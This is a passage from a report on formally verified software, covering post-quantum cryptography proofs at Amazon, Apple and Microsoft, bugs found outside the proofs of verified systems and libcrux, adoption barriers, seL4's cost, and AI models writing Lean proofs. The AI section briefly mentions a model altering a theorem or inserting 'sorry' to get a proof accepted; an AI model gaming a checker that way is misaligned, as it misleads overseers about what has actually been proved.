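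ML-KEM works modulo 3,329, and the code usually stores each number in a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. To save time, programmers let the numbers grow and reduce them only when they might overflow. Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* warns that tests can miss mistakes here, because typical values are much smaller than the worst case.

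Each C function in mlkem-native has a contract that states how large its inputs and outputs can be, and CBMC checks that the contracts fit together. HOL Light proves that one assembly routine gives correct results, with outputs between −23,594 and 23,594, for inputs between −8,191 and 8,191. CBMC uses only these size limits, which the developers copy from one proof to the other by hand. According to mlkem-native's own account of its proofs, a copying mistake could invalidate the combined claim.

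The same document says that nobody has proved that the C code computes ML-KEM correctly or runs in constant time, though the developers test for both. So "formally verified" means much more for mlkem-native's assembly than for its C code.

*Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) reports 191 CBMC proofs and 36 HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM. One pair of routines with about 500 lines of code needed 300 to 400 lines of proof, while another routine with 150 lines of code needed 2,800. Engineers wrote the HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM by hand. For ML-DSA, a related signature algorithm, an engineer used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to prove the counterparts of these routines in about three weeks.

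AWS-LC switched from the C reference code to mlkem-native between versions 3.1 and 4.0 of its certified release. The table shows operations per second:

| Operation | Intel: before | Intel: after | Graviton3: before | Graviton3: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a key pair | 30,899 | 65,146 | 29,617 | 71,134 |
| Create and encrypt a shared key | 30,623 | 61,233 | 28,482 | 66,874 |
| Recover the shared key | 25,141 | 51,545 | 23,919 | 64,765 |

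The speedup ranges from 2.0 to 2.7 times. (Amazon's stated 2.3 for the last operation on Graviton3 doesn't match its own figures.) Much of the speedup presumably comes from replacing portable C with assembly, so these results don't show that verified code is faster than equally optimised unverified code.

mlkem-native has spread beyond Amazon. Kostic (2026), in *AWS-LC*, reports that libOQS, a library from the Open Quantum Safe project, uses it as its default ML-KEM.

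### Apple and Microsoft prove their own code

In May 2026, Apple published proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA in corecrypto, the library in its operating systems, which runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Engineers first used SAW to show that the C code matches a Cryptol model. They then translated the model into Isabelle and proved that it matches the standard. They also proved that each handwritten assembly routine gives the same result as the C routine it replaces. The work took more than 50,000 proof steps and exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA, which could have produced wrong output in rare cases.

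Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would rewrite parts of SymCrypt, the library behind Windows and Azure, in Rust. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the first complete proofs, for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. If a Rust function changes an array in place, the Lean version takes an array and returns a new one, which is much easier to reason about. Rust's rules about which code may change data make this translation safe.

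Engineers also write the standard in Lean, keeping its structure so that reviewers can compare the two line by line. AI agents help write the proofs, and Lean checks them. Microsoft says this saves a lot of specialist time, but it gives no figures for the time saved or for how the new code's speed compares with the old code's. The verified code is in preview builds of Windows, so it doesn't quite meet the earlier definition of adoption. Microsoft plans to add ML-DSA, AES-GCM and FrodoKEM, another post-quantum method.

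The proofs in these libraries cover different properties:

| Code | Proved | Left to design, review or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat-Crypto in BoringSSL | Correct arithmetic | Timing; the rest of each algorithm |
| HACL\* | Correct results, memory safety, constant-time source code | Timing after compilation |
| AES-256-GCM and SHA-384 in AWS-LC | Correct results, no undefined behaviour | Timing |
| s2n-bignum | Correct results from the machine code | Some timing, where proofs are still in progress |
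| mlkem-native, assembly | Correct results, memory safety, constant-time instructions | Timing effects outside the processor model |
| mlkem-native, C | Memory safety, no integer overflow | Correct results, timing |
| corecrypto | Correct results | Timing; some message lengths in ML-DSA |
| SymCrypt in Rust | Correct results (Rust itself prevents many memory errors) | Timing; models of special processor instructions |

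### Did maintainers want the proofs or the speed?

Maintainers may have adopted this code because it was fast and easy to install, with the proofs as a bonus. The people who wrote the proofs partly support this explanation. Project Everest says that, without strong performance, many conversations with potential users would have been "non-starters". Cryspen (2025), a company that sells verified cryptography, calls a twofold speed advantage over BoringSSL's reference code "a great argument for at-scale deployment".

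Amazon's treatment of Curve25519 also supports the sceptic. AWS-LC used Fiat-Crypto's code for this curve until AWS replaced it with assembly tuned to particular processors (AWS, 2024). Both versions came with proofs that their arithmetic was correct, so having a proof can't explain the change.

Easy integration also mattered. Maintainers could copy a few HACL\* files into their own code instead of depending on a whole library. They also wanted C that looked handwritten, so they could review it and, if necessary, maintain it without the researchers. Everest's developers added brackets to arithmetic expressions because maintainers found the code hard to read without them. EverCrypt's automatic choice of the fastest version came with a proof, but nobody outside the project asked for it because most users already had their own way of choosing.

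But speed alone doesn't easily explain another episode with Curve25519. In 2017, researchers published a very fast version that used new Intel instructions. Mozilla and WireGuard were interested, but they turned away because they couldn't trust the code after testers found several bugs in it. Everest's team then built and proved a version based on the same design, and both Firefox's library and the Linux kernel adopted it. It was also faster than the original, so speed may still have played a part.

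These accounts of Mozilla, WireGuard and Python come from Everest's team, which had an interest in both its proofs and its code. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft have explained their own decisions, and all three put more weight on correctness. Apple already had fast code and still spent years of specialist effort proving it correct, which would make little sense if it wanted only speed. Amazon lists the security of customers' data first among its goals, followed by speed and ease of maintenance. Microsoft says it now verifies the Rust its engineers write because the strongest guarantees used to require specialised tools and generated code that product teams found hard to adopt.

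The proofs may also have helped make the code fast. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* says that the company's verified code often runs faster than the code it replaces, partly because engineers feel safe trying riskier optimisations. The developers of mlkem-native, for example, write readable assembly and use a program called SLOTHY to rearrange the instructions to suit a particular processor. They wrote the HOL Light proof so that it still works after the rearrangement, so they don't have to trust SLOTHY or check its output by hand.

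Speed and easy installation therefore seem to have been necessary, at least for code from outside. The proofs gave maintainers a reason to accept complicated optimisations they might otherwise have rejected.

### What part did contests play?

No verification contest appears to have selected any of these tools. Apple gives the fullest account of how it chose, and doesn't mention a contest ranking. It evaluated several tools and existing verified libraries, and rejected most of them because they didn't support its processors, checked only one programming language at a time or required extensive new developer tools. Apple already used Isabelle to verify hardware.

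Most of the proofs rely on proof assistants or on F\*, and no large contest ranks these tools on industrial code. CBMC is the exception because it has long been entered in SV-COMP, but Amazon was already using it on other C libraries. Amazon's experts also mattered. John Harrison, who created HOL Light, wrote most of the proofs for mlkem-native's Arm assembly.

Contests between solvers could have had an indirect effect, because F\* sends many of its proof steps to the solver Z3. A full build of Everest's software makes about 66,000 such queries. But the team kept using a 2019 version of Z3 and began moving to a newer one only in 2024, so HACL\*'s proofs did not benefit from solver improvements for five years.

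## How much assurance do deployed proofs give?

Browsers and operating systems now run cryptographic code that comes with proofs, but each proof covers only part of what users rely on. An error can survive in five places:

- the specification, which may be wrong or incomplete;
- unverified code at the boundary, which passes data to and from the verified part;
- assumptions about the compiler, the hardware or the available memory;
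- the verification tools;
- the link between proof and code, if nobody reruns the proof or the code has changed since.

Researchers have looked for such errors in distributed systems, a compiler and cryptographic libraries. They found many, mostly outside the parts that the proofs covered.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which each keep copies of data on several machines. IronFleet's developers verified it in Dafny, and the other two teams used Coq (now Rocq). Fonseca's team read the code and ran it while duplicating network messages and simulating disk errors.

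| Where the bug lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary code and what it relies on | 0 | 8 | 3 |

One of Chapar's boundary bugs broke its main promise, that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. In simplified form:

1. Ann stores "no question", then replaces it with "Lunch?".
2. Ben reads "Lunch?" and stores the reply "Yes".
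3. The network delivers Ann's first message a second time, and a server overwrites "Lunch?" with "no question".
4. Cara reads "Yes", looks up the question and finds "no question".

Chapar's proof shows that its algorithm is correct if the network delivers every message exactly once. But the program's boundary code sent messages by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate them.

Nine of the eleven boundary bugs made servers crash or hang, which is serious for systems meant to survive crashes. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no boundary bugs.

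The boundary code amounted to only a few hundred lines per system, but it didn't necessarily start with more bugs per line than the rest. Suppose a system has 10,000 lines of core code and 500 at the boundary, with one bug per 500 lines throughout. The core then has 20 bugs and the boundary has one. If a proof removes 19 of the core's bugs, the boundary has half the remaining bugs in less than 5 per cent of the code.

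All three systems were research prototypes, so their developers had less reason than a company would have to polish the unverified parts. Deployed systems may have a different mix of bugs.

### Specifications that permit too much

If a client gets no reply, it sends its request again. A server that carries out both copies of "add 1" will add 2. IronFleet's code detects repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the detection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

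IronFleet's developers knew about the gap but didn't consider it a bug, because they understood linearizability, the guarantee they had proved, differently. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. Experts can disagree about what a specification guarantees, so a customer who hears only that the system is "verified" is unlikely to know.

Chapar's specification bug was a simple mistake. A test program was supposed to check that a photo is visible whenever a post says "Uploaded", but the programmer tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so the check could never fail. Priya and colleagues found similar flaws in Amazon's proofs.

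### A build script that passed every program

IronFleet used a script called NuBuild to run Dafny on each file and read the result. When the solver crashed, Dafny's output could look like this:

```
Dafny program verifier finished with 12 verified, 0 errors
Prover error: Prover died
```

IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit copy of the Z3 solver with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 couldn't start. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, stopped reading the output after the first line, recorded a success and built the program. It would even pass a program that asserted something false.

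In another case, Dafny reported no errors after a user interrupted it. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the part of the verifier that does the reasoning, but they hadn't set out to examine it. UAutomizer's three wrong proofs at SV-COMP 2026 show that this part of a verifier can fail too.

### Limits that the proof leaves out

One of Verdi's bugs crashed code generated from a verified program. When a server returns after a failure, the leader lists the requests that server missed, using a generated function that calls itself once for each request. Each call uses some memory, so if the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader ran out of memory for these calls and crashed. The returning server could then crash the next leader in the same way, and eventually bring down the whole system.

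The function is proved to compute the right list, but the proof doesn't cover how much memory that requires. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but not this one.

### Testing a verified compiler against ordinary ones

A proof about C code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested that assumption in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) using Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the majority, its compiler was probably wrong.

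Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. One of them was CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. CompCert mishandled this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

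The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is smaller than both, so the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0. Yang and colleagues found six bugs of this kind, all in CompCert's unverified front end.

Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The model placed no limit on the field, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected it, so no wrong program resulted.

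CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only tested compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, even after about six years of processor time. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested, but not in CompCert's.

This comparison is unusually good evidence that proofs reduce defects, because verified and unverified programs faced the same kind of test. Part of the difference may arise because a simpler compiler would have fewer bugs even without a proof. However, complicated optimisations can't explain all of it, because Csmith also found 11 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM that appeared with their optimisations switched off.

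Testing also improved the ordinary compilers. LLVM 2.6 produced wrong code for about 0.25 per cent of a million random programs. For version 2.8, released after its developers had fixed many of the reported bugs, the rate was 0.0002 per cent, or one program in 500,000. The true improvement may be smaller, since the developers had fixed the sort of bug that Csmith finds. Csmith also didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings or unions, so neither LLVM's low rate nor CompCert's clean record covers them.

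### Thirteen defects in libcrux and hpke-rs

A recent dispute about verified software concerns libcrux, a Rust library that supplied some of Firefox's post-quantum code and that its developer, Cryspen, advertised as formally verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026) counts thirteen defects in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. It places nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

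His firm, Symbolic Software, published most of the details in three posts in February 2026. The first, *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), covers errors outside the proofs. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He agreed that verified libraries have bugs in their unverified parts, but said that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. In response, Symbolic Software looked for bugs in that verified code.

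| Defect | Where it lay | Effect on the running program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arguments in a substitute for a SHA-3 instruction | Unproved code | Wrong keys and signatures on some machines |
| Byte-order error between versions for different processors | Unproved code | Decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol |
| No check for an all-zero shared secret | Unproved code | An attacker can make keys predictable |
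| Message counter limited to 32 bits | Unproved code | Values that must be unique repeat after 4.3 billion messages |
| ECDSA signatures have a second valid form | Unproved code | Can confuse systems that identify data by its signature |
| Key generation for Ed25519 loses 5 bits of randomness | Unproved code | Little practical effect |
| Program stops when decryption fails | Unproved code | One malformed message causes a crash |
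| ML-DSA size limit about twice too high | Unproved code | Accepts some signatures that the standard rejects |
| ML-DSA count checked one step late | Unproved code | Accepts some malformed signatures |
| Wrong rounding constant for ML-KEM | Specification | None |
| Missing step in ML-KEM encryption | Specification | None |
| False statement about 12-bit numbers | Proof | None reported |
| Wrong definition of multiplication | Specification for ML-DSA proofs | None |

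Most of these errors were almost certainly real. Filippo Valsorda, who doesn't work for either firm, reported the SHA-3 error in November 2025. GitLab's list of security advisories, *libcrux-ml-dsa*, includes that error and both ML-DSA code errors. Cryspen's own advisory for hpke-rs, reproduced by GCVE (2026), credits Kobeissi with reporting the missing check for zero. The ECDSA item is more debatable because Symbolic Software supports it mainly with rules for Bitcoin, which not every application has to follow.

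### Small mistakes on both sides of the boundary

An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 130,994. libcrux's programmers wrote `2 <<` where they needed `1 <<`, which raised the limit to 262,066. The format can't represent a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. Someone with the signing key could therefore create signatures that libcrux accepted and other libraries rejected.

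Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports that Cryspen had marked 27 ML-DSA modules for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding. The top-level code for signing, verifying signatures and generating keys wasn't among them. Cryspen fixed both ML-DSA code errors in March 2026.

The errors in the specifications were just as small. ML-KEM shortens numbers before sending them, and the recipient restores their approximate values. To restore a d-bit number y, the standard requires

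⌊(3,329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Adding half the divisor first makes the result round to the nearest whole number. libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead, which is right for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 4, the specification therefore restores 0 as ⌊1,664 / 16⌋ = 104.

The running code used the correct formula. For d = 11, the specification's formula agrees with it on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, although Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) claims that the two disagree on every input. Still, nobody could have completed a proof that the code matched this specification, so the mistake could survive only because nobody had checked that proof.

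In the specification for ML-DSA's fast Intel code, a function that should multiply x by y multiplied x by itself, so 3 times 5 gave 9. F\* had no access to this definition and relied on separate statements describing ordinary multiplication, which Cryspen had set it to accept without proof. Symbolic Software argues that the proofs therefore rest on false premises, which is true of the files as they stood. But correcting the definition makes the statements true, so proofs that used only those statements would probably still pass.

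### Proofs that nobody ran

F\* lets developers "admit" a statement, which makes F\* accept it without checking. This is useful while a proof is unfinished. According to Symbolic Software, libcrux's build system admitted slow modules by default, and no automated job in the repository ever turned on the full checks.

One of those modules contained the false statement about 12-bit numbers. The statement was that each number the function extracts fits in a single bit, but the numbers can be as large as 4,095. A developer had apparently copied the line from the one-bit version. Cryspen's table of verification results listed the module's correctness proof as complete, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F\* had not fully checked it.

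Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen accepts a proposed change only if all the code passes verification, but this conflicts with the build settings that Symbolic Software quotes. Those settings were in a public repository, so on this point Symbolic Software's evidence is stronger than Bhargavan's general description.

However, Bhargavan's main claim is defensible. None of the thirteen defects involved running code that gave wrong results after F\* had checked a proof of its correctness. Symbolic Software counts specifications and proofs as "verified code", whereas Bhargavan apparently meant only the program itself. The distinction offers users limited reassurance, because a library with unchecked proofs gives less assurance than its documentation describes, even if its code is correct.

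A later bug may be a more direct test of the claim. In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41337 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Ml-Dsa* described an error in the fast Intel version of ML-DSA that could make it accept an invalid signature under a maliciously generated key. The advisory doesn't state whether a proof covered the faulty function.

The tools are also disputed. libcrux's developers use hax to translate Rust code into F\*, and the proof is about the translation. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) reports several kinds of difference between the Rust code and hax's output. If the translation changes the meaning of the code, a correct F\* proof may not apply to the Rust program that people run.

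Both sides have commercial interests, since Symbolic Software audits cryptographic code and Cryspen sells it. The dispute has changed some of Cryspen's practices. Cryspen's *Security Policy* promises advisories for all releases with bug fixes from February 2026 onward and describes libcrux as pre-release software.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. Companies can improve both without inventing new verification methods.

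### Do verified components have fewer defects?

CompCert's results suggest that proofs prevent bugs in the parts of a system they cover, and Fonseca and colleagues found something similar in distributed systems. They searched three verified systems for errors in the protocols, the rules by which machines agree on the order of requests, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four mature systems without proofs (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra) and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

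Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug counts directly. The unverified systems were larger, had many more users and offered features that the verified prototypes lacked. The researchers also looked for new bugs in the prototypes but relied on existing reports for the unverified systems.

In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) also objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques. He asked which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. Neither the CompCert experiment nor the study of distributed systems shows which one does. A team that put the resources needed for a proof into testing and review instead might also have removed most of the protocol bugs.

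Of the 555 bugs in the sample of bug reports, only about 2 per cent were in protocols, while 230 were in the code that stores data on each machine and 160 were in management tools. Proofs of the protocols could therefore have prevented at most about 2 per cent of the reported bugs. Protocol bugs may be more damaging than average, but verification seems to have gone to the part with the most interesting theory, even though other parts had far more bugs.

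HACL\* has a longer record in deployed software. Bhargavan reports that its developers found errors in the specifications twice in nine years. Bugs were more common in the 1,800 lines of hand-written C that support about 135,000 lines of generated code. Bhargavan helped create HACL\*, so his account is not independent, but Firefox and Linux developers have also reviewed and tested the code.

Only the adopters or the tools' makers have described the benefits of many other deployed proofs, including those for Amazon's authorization engine, Microsoft's message parsers in Hyper-V and Apple's cryptographic code. Their accounts don't include defect rates for similar code without proofs. Outside checks, such as Priya and colleagues' work on one of Amazon's C libraries, have been narrower.

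### The problem of choosing what to verify

Even with good defect counts, a comparison between verified and unverified code could mislead, because companies tend to verify code that already gets the most care. Suppose a company has two parsers. The first reads data from attackers, so engineers have reviewed it heavily and only two defects remain. The second has ten defects. The company verifies the first parser, and the proof exposes one of its two defects.

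Verification removed 50 per cent of the defects in the verified parser, leaving one. The unverified parser has ten, so comparing the two would overstate the reduction as 90 per cent. Small programs with clear specifications are easier to verify, and they would probably have fewer defects even without verification.

Bias can also make verified code look worse, because a company may verify the code that is hardest to get right, and researchers search harder for bugs in software described as verified. Kobeissi's thirteen defects therefore can't show whether libcrux is better or worse than an ordinary library of the same age.

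A fairer study would give two teams the same specification and budget, ask only one to write proofs, and have outsiders test both programs. Random testing of compilers comes close to that outside testing. Amazon's live comparison of its two authorization engines couldn't show which had fewer defects, because it used the old engine as the standard for correctness.

### What a correct contest answer leaves untested

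SV-COMP tests verifiers partly on faulty programs, which they must not accept. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers do the same on a small scale, by running their verifier on programs that should fail verification.

A verification contest supplies the property and the harness and treats both as correct. Nobody checks whether the property protects users or whether the real program calls the function the way the harness assumes. Entrants also don't have to compile the program, connect it to a network or repeat the proof after the code changes. All of this affects how much assurance a deployed proof gives, although the proof itself doesn't test any of it either.

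The studies of distributed systems and of Cryspen's libraries reported 29 defects between them, only three of which were in verification tools. A contest might have exposed one of the three, a verifier that reported success after an interruption, because organisers stop tools that exceed the time limit. It would have missed the other two, because NuBuild was IronFleet's own script, which no contest would have run, and the incompatible libraries were a packaging mistake.

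Contests could have helped indirectly with the false statement about 12-bit numbers. Cryspen's build skipped that module because it was slow to verify, and a faster solver might have removed the reason for skipping it. The other 25 defects needed a better specification, proofs for more of the code, or ordinary testing and review.

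## Why do most firms use no formal methods, and is AI changing that?

Most companies don't use a verifier, so they never have to choose between them. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that industrial engineers seldom use formal methods, even when they build medical devices or aircraft. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) list successes in aviation, railways and cloud services in *Formal Methods*, but add that many depended on a single determined academic who adapted a tool to a partner's software.

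### What the experts blame

For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) sent 30 questions to 170 experts in June 2020, and 130 replied. Only 3 per cent called the impact of formal methods on industrial software development a success, while 64 per cent called it a partial success and 29 per cent a partial failure. About a quarter thought the methods were ready for extensive use in industry.

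The experts could choose up to 12 reasons why adoption is not wider. These are some of their answers:

| Limiting factor | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and no professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods don't fit the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| The learning curve is steep | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
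| Managers don't know about the methods | 57.7% |
| There are too many methods and too few independent comparisons | 28.5% |
| The methods cost too much, with no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

In many of the popular answers, the problem was people who don't know the methods or won't learn them. This may be partly because the panel consisted largely of conference chairs, invited speakers and prize winners, who had built careers on formal methods. An engineer who had tried a verifier and given it up might have ranked cost higher.

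When the experts were asked which academic policies would do most for industrial adoption, 79 per cent chose joint projects with industry. Only 27 per cent chose more resources and credit for software competitions, the lowest share for any of the nine policies, even though each expert could pick up to seven.

Most of the panel also believed that formal methods pay for themselves, usually in the medium and long term. Huisman and colleagues, who favour wider use, say it is very difficult, if not impossible, to produce concrete figures for costs and benefits. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) found that professionals in Europe and North America increasingly intend to use formal methods. But a manager still has to justify the expense.

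### What people who write proofs report

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions who work with deductive verifiers or proof assistants, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Nine interviewees worked in industry, though 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. Seventeen of the 30 helped develop tools they used.

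The need for expertise was the most common complaint, raised by 19 of the 29. Sixteen worried about slow tools, 12 about keeping proofs up to date and 10 about whether the benefits justify the cost. Several found it hardest to work out what to prove. One called turning a user's intention into a precise statement "the bottleneck", and 11 said verification is feasible only where the requirements are already well defined.

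Brugger and colleagues draw four conditions for success from the interviews:

- apply verification to the most critical components;
- start early in development;
- use mature tools;
- fit the tools into the way engineers already work.

The advice to start early conflicts with other advice from the interviews, to verify code that has stopped changing. A team that starts early has to repair its proofs as the design changes, but waiting may leave it with code whose structure makes proofs hard, as happened to Microsoft with Hyper-V.

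The interviewees all had some connection with verification, so the study can't show directly why other firms don't use it. But even the committed users among them see it as worthwhile only in some cases. Twenty-two of the 29 named the criticality of the software as a main factor in whether verification is useful.

### A seller's account

Galois, a contract research shop with 110 people (Dodds 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*), worked on Amazon's cryptographic proofs and meets firms that are interested in formal methods but undecided. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* reports that in the large majority of cases, the company and the client could not find a formal-methods project that would help the client. This is a seller's view, based on one employee's sales calls and without any counts, but much of it runs against the company's commercial interest, which makes it more believable.

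One obstacle is that a proof often has little value until the main theorem is finished, and a client's first budget may pay only for some definitions. When Galois suggests a project that takes four times as long and costs eight times as much, most clients don't call back. With testing, a client can find a few bugs quickly and then decide whether to pay for more.

Many clients also place almost no value on having fewer bugs. One maker of high-assurance systems thought its product was already more reliable than its competitors' and that improving reliability further would not affect sales. It did want to reduce the work of compliance testing, because its engineers had to write huge numbers of tests by hand before the company could sell the product.

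Even a client who cares about correctness may get more from cheaper methods. If a company has hardly any tests, Galois finds it hard to argue that a proof should come first. The code Galois verified for Amazon had already been through years of analysis and review in OpenSSL and BoringSSL. Few companies have code that important and well tested.

The work a proof will take is also hard to predict. Galois proved one set of Amazon's theorems for fixed key sizes and then for keys of any size. The two versions looked very similar, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. The results came with 30 to 40 technical caveats, which matter to anyone who relies on the proofs but tend to disappear as the results pass from engineers to executives to the press office.

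Galois thinks engineers who avoid formal methods are usually weighing costs and benefits sensibly, not acting mainly out of ignorance or conservatism. Amazon and Microsoft are evidence for this, because both have world-class experts and plenty of money but still prove only selected parts of their software. Training does matter, because a shortage of specialists raises the price of every proof. But a company full of trained engineers would still have to decide whether a proof was a better use of their time than more tests.

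### What seL4 cost

The best-known example of that effort is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware). Its developers proved in Isabelle that the C code does what its specification requires. The car maker NIO has used seL4 in production vehicles since 2024.

Kleppmann puts the cost as of 2009 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code. Other totals differ because they include different work:

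| Effort | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 person-years | The first correctness proof, without reusable frameworks | Heiser |
| 20 person-years | The proof as of 2009 | Kleppmann |
| About 25 person-years | Design, documentation, programming and proof | Trustworthy Systems |

The lowest figure comes from Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, and works out at just over a quarter of a day per line. The highest comes from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, and includes new research and tools, as well as exploratory work the team later dropped. At the time, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, leaving out the code that starts the machine and 600 lines of assembly.

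Heiser argues that seL4 cost no more than conventional development of high-assurance code, which gives no such guarantee. Even so, he thinks only a highly reusable component can justify the effort. He also reports that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If the specification doubles in size, the work roughly quadruples:

effort ∝ n²,  so  (2n)² = 4n²

In theory, splitting the specification into k independent parts would reduce the effort from n² to k × (n/k)² = n²/k, so ten parts would take a tenth of the work. But seL4's functions depend heavily on each other, so its developers could not split its specification this way.

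Amazon's authorization engine, a more recent case, has about 4 lines of specification and proof for each line of implementation, compared with 23 for seL4. At Amazon, Dafny's solver filled in many steps that an Isabelle user would write out, and the engineers lengthened some proofs on purpose to make them more stable. The two ratios therefore don't show that proofs now take a fifth of the work. The blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) presents a table of such ratios as an example of misleading statistics.

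Less ambitious methods cost less, as with the two weeks per function that researchers spent on Intel's TDX firmware.

### After the first proof

The seL4 team has updated and extended its proofs continually since 2009, according to a post on the seL4 mailing list. Heiser puts the proof base at well over a million lines, five times its original size, while the kernel has grown only to 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Much of the proof growth comes from proving more properties and covering other processors, so it doesn't measure upkeep alone. The project doesn't seem to have published how many person-years upkeep has taken.

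According to the mailing-list post, the main reasons for changing the kernel are new features, simpler interfaces and better performance. If a performance improvement leaves the specification unchanged, engineers need to repair only the proof. A new feature usually changes the specification too, so somebody has to decide what the kernel should now do. The post calls predicting the effort of a proof repair "a bit of a black art".

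The proof can also lag behind the code. The seL4 kernel, famous for its proof, has a version for systems that mix urgent and less urgent tasks, and Heiser expects that version's verification to finish in 2027. Until then, a company that wants those features has to use unverified code.

Using seL4 takes expertise too. Heiser reports that most successful deployments involved either working closely with its creators or hiring several graduates from his university, UNSW Sydney.

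### How an AI system writes a proof

Large language models could reduce the work needed to write and repair proofs. They often make mistakes, but a proof assistant can check their output. The model generates a proof, the proof assistant accepts it or returns an error, and the model uses the error to try again, so no person needs to read the failed attempts.

Take the corrected `midpoint` function, written here in Lean:

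```lean
def midpoint (low high : Nat) : Nat :=
  low + (high - low) / 2

theorem midpoint_between (low high : Nat) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ midpoint low high ∧ midpoint low high ≤ high := by
  constructor <;> omega
```

The theorem states that the result lies between the two inputs. The last line is the model's proposed proof. It splits the claim into two inequalities and applies `omega`, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic. Lean rejects it, because `omega` doesn't look up the definition of `midpoint` and so treats the result as an arbitrary number. After reading the error, the model adds a step:

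```lean
  unfold midpoint
  constructor <;> omega
```

`omega` can now use the formula, and Lean accepts the proof. On a large project, an AI system may repeat this cycle thousands of times.

Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof. The checker can be small, and Lean (2026) lists several independent ones, written in C++, Rust and Lean, that check the same proofs, so a disagreement can expose a bug in one of them. Users must still check that the model hasn't altered the theorem or inserted `sorry`, a command that makes Lean accept an unproved step with a warning. Cryspen's unchecked F\* proofs show the risk of not enforcing such rules.

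A valid proof can also miss the defect that matters. The same proof would pass for the original, faulty formula, `(low + high) / 2`, because Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit and the addition can't overflow. The person who stated the theorem left out the size limit on machine integers, so the defect goes undetected even though the model and the checker made no mistake.

### What AI systems have proved

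The most striking documented software project is the conversion of zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Kim Morrison of the Lean organisation had Claude, a general-purpose AI model, do the conversion. Claude wrote a readable version, ran the library's existing tests on it and then proved properties of it. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in the result.

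The main theorem is, in simplified form:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data,  if data is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes

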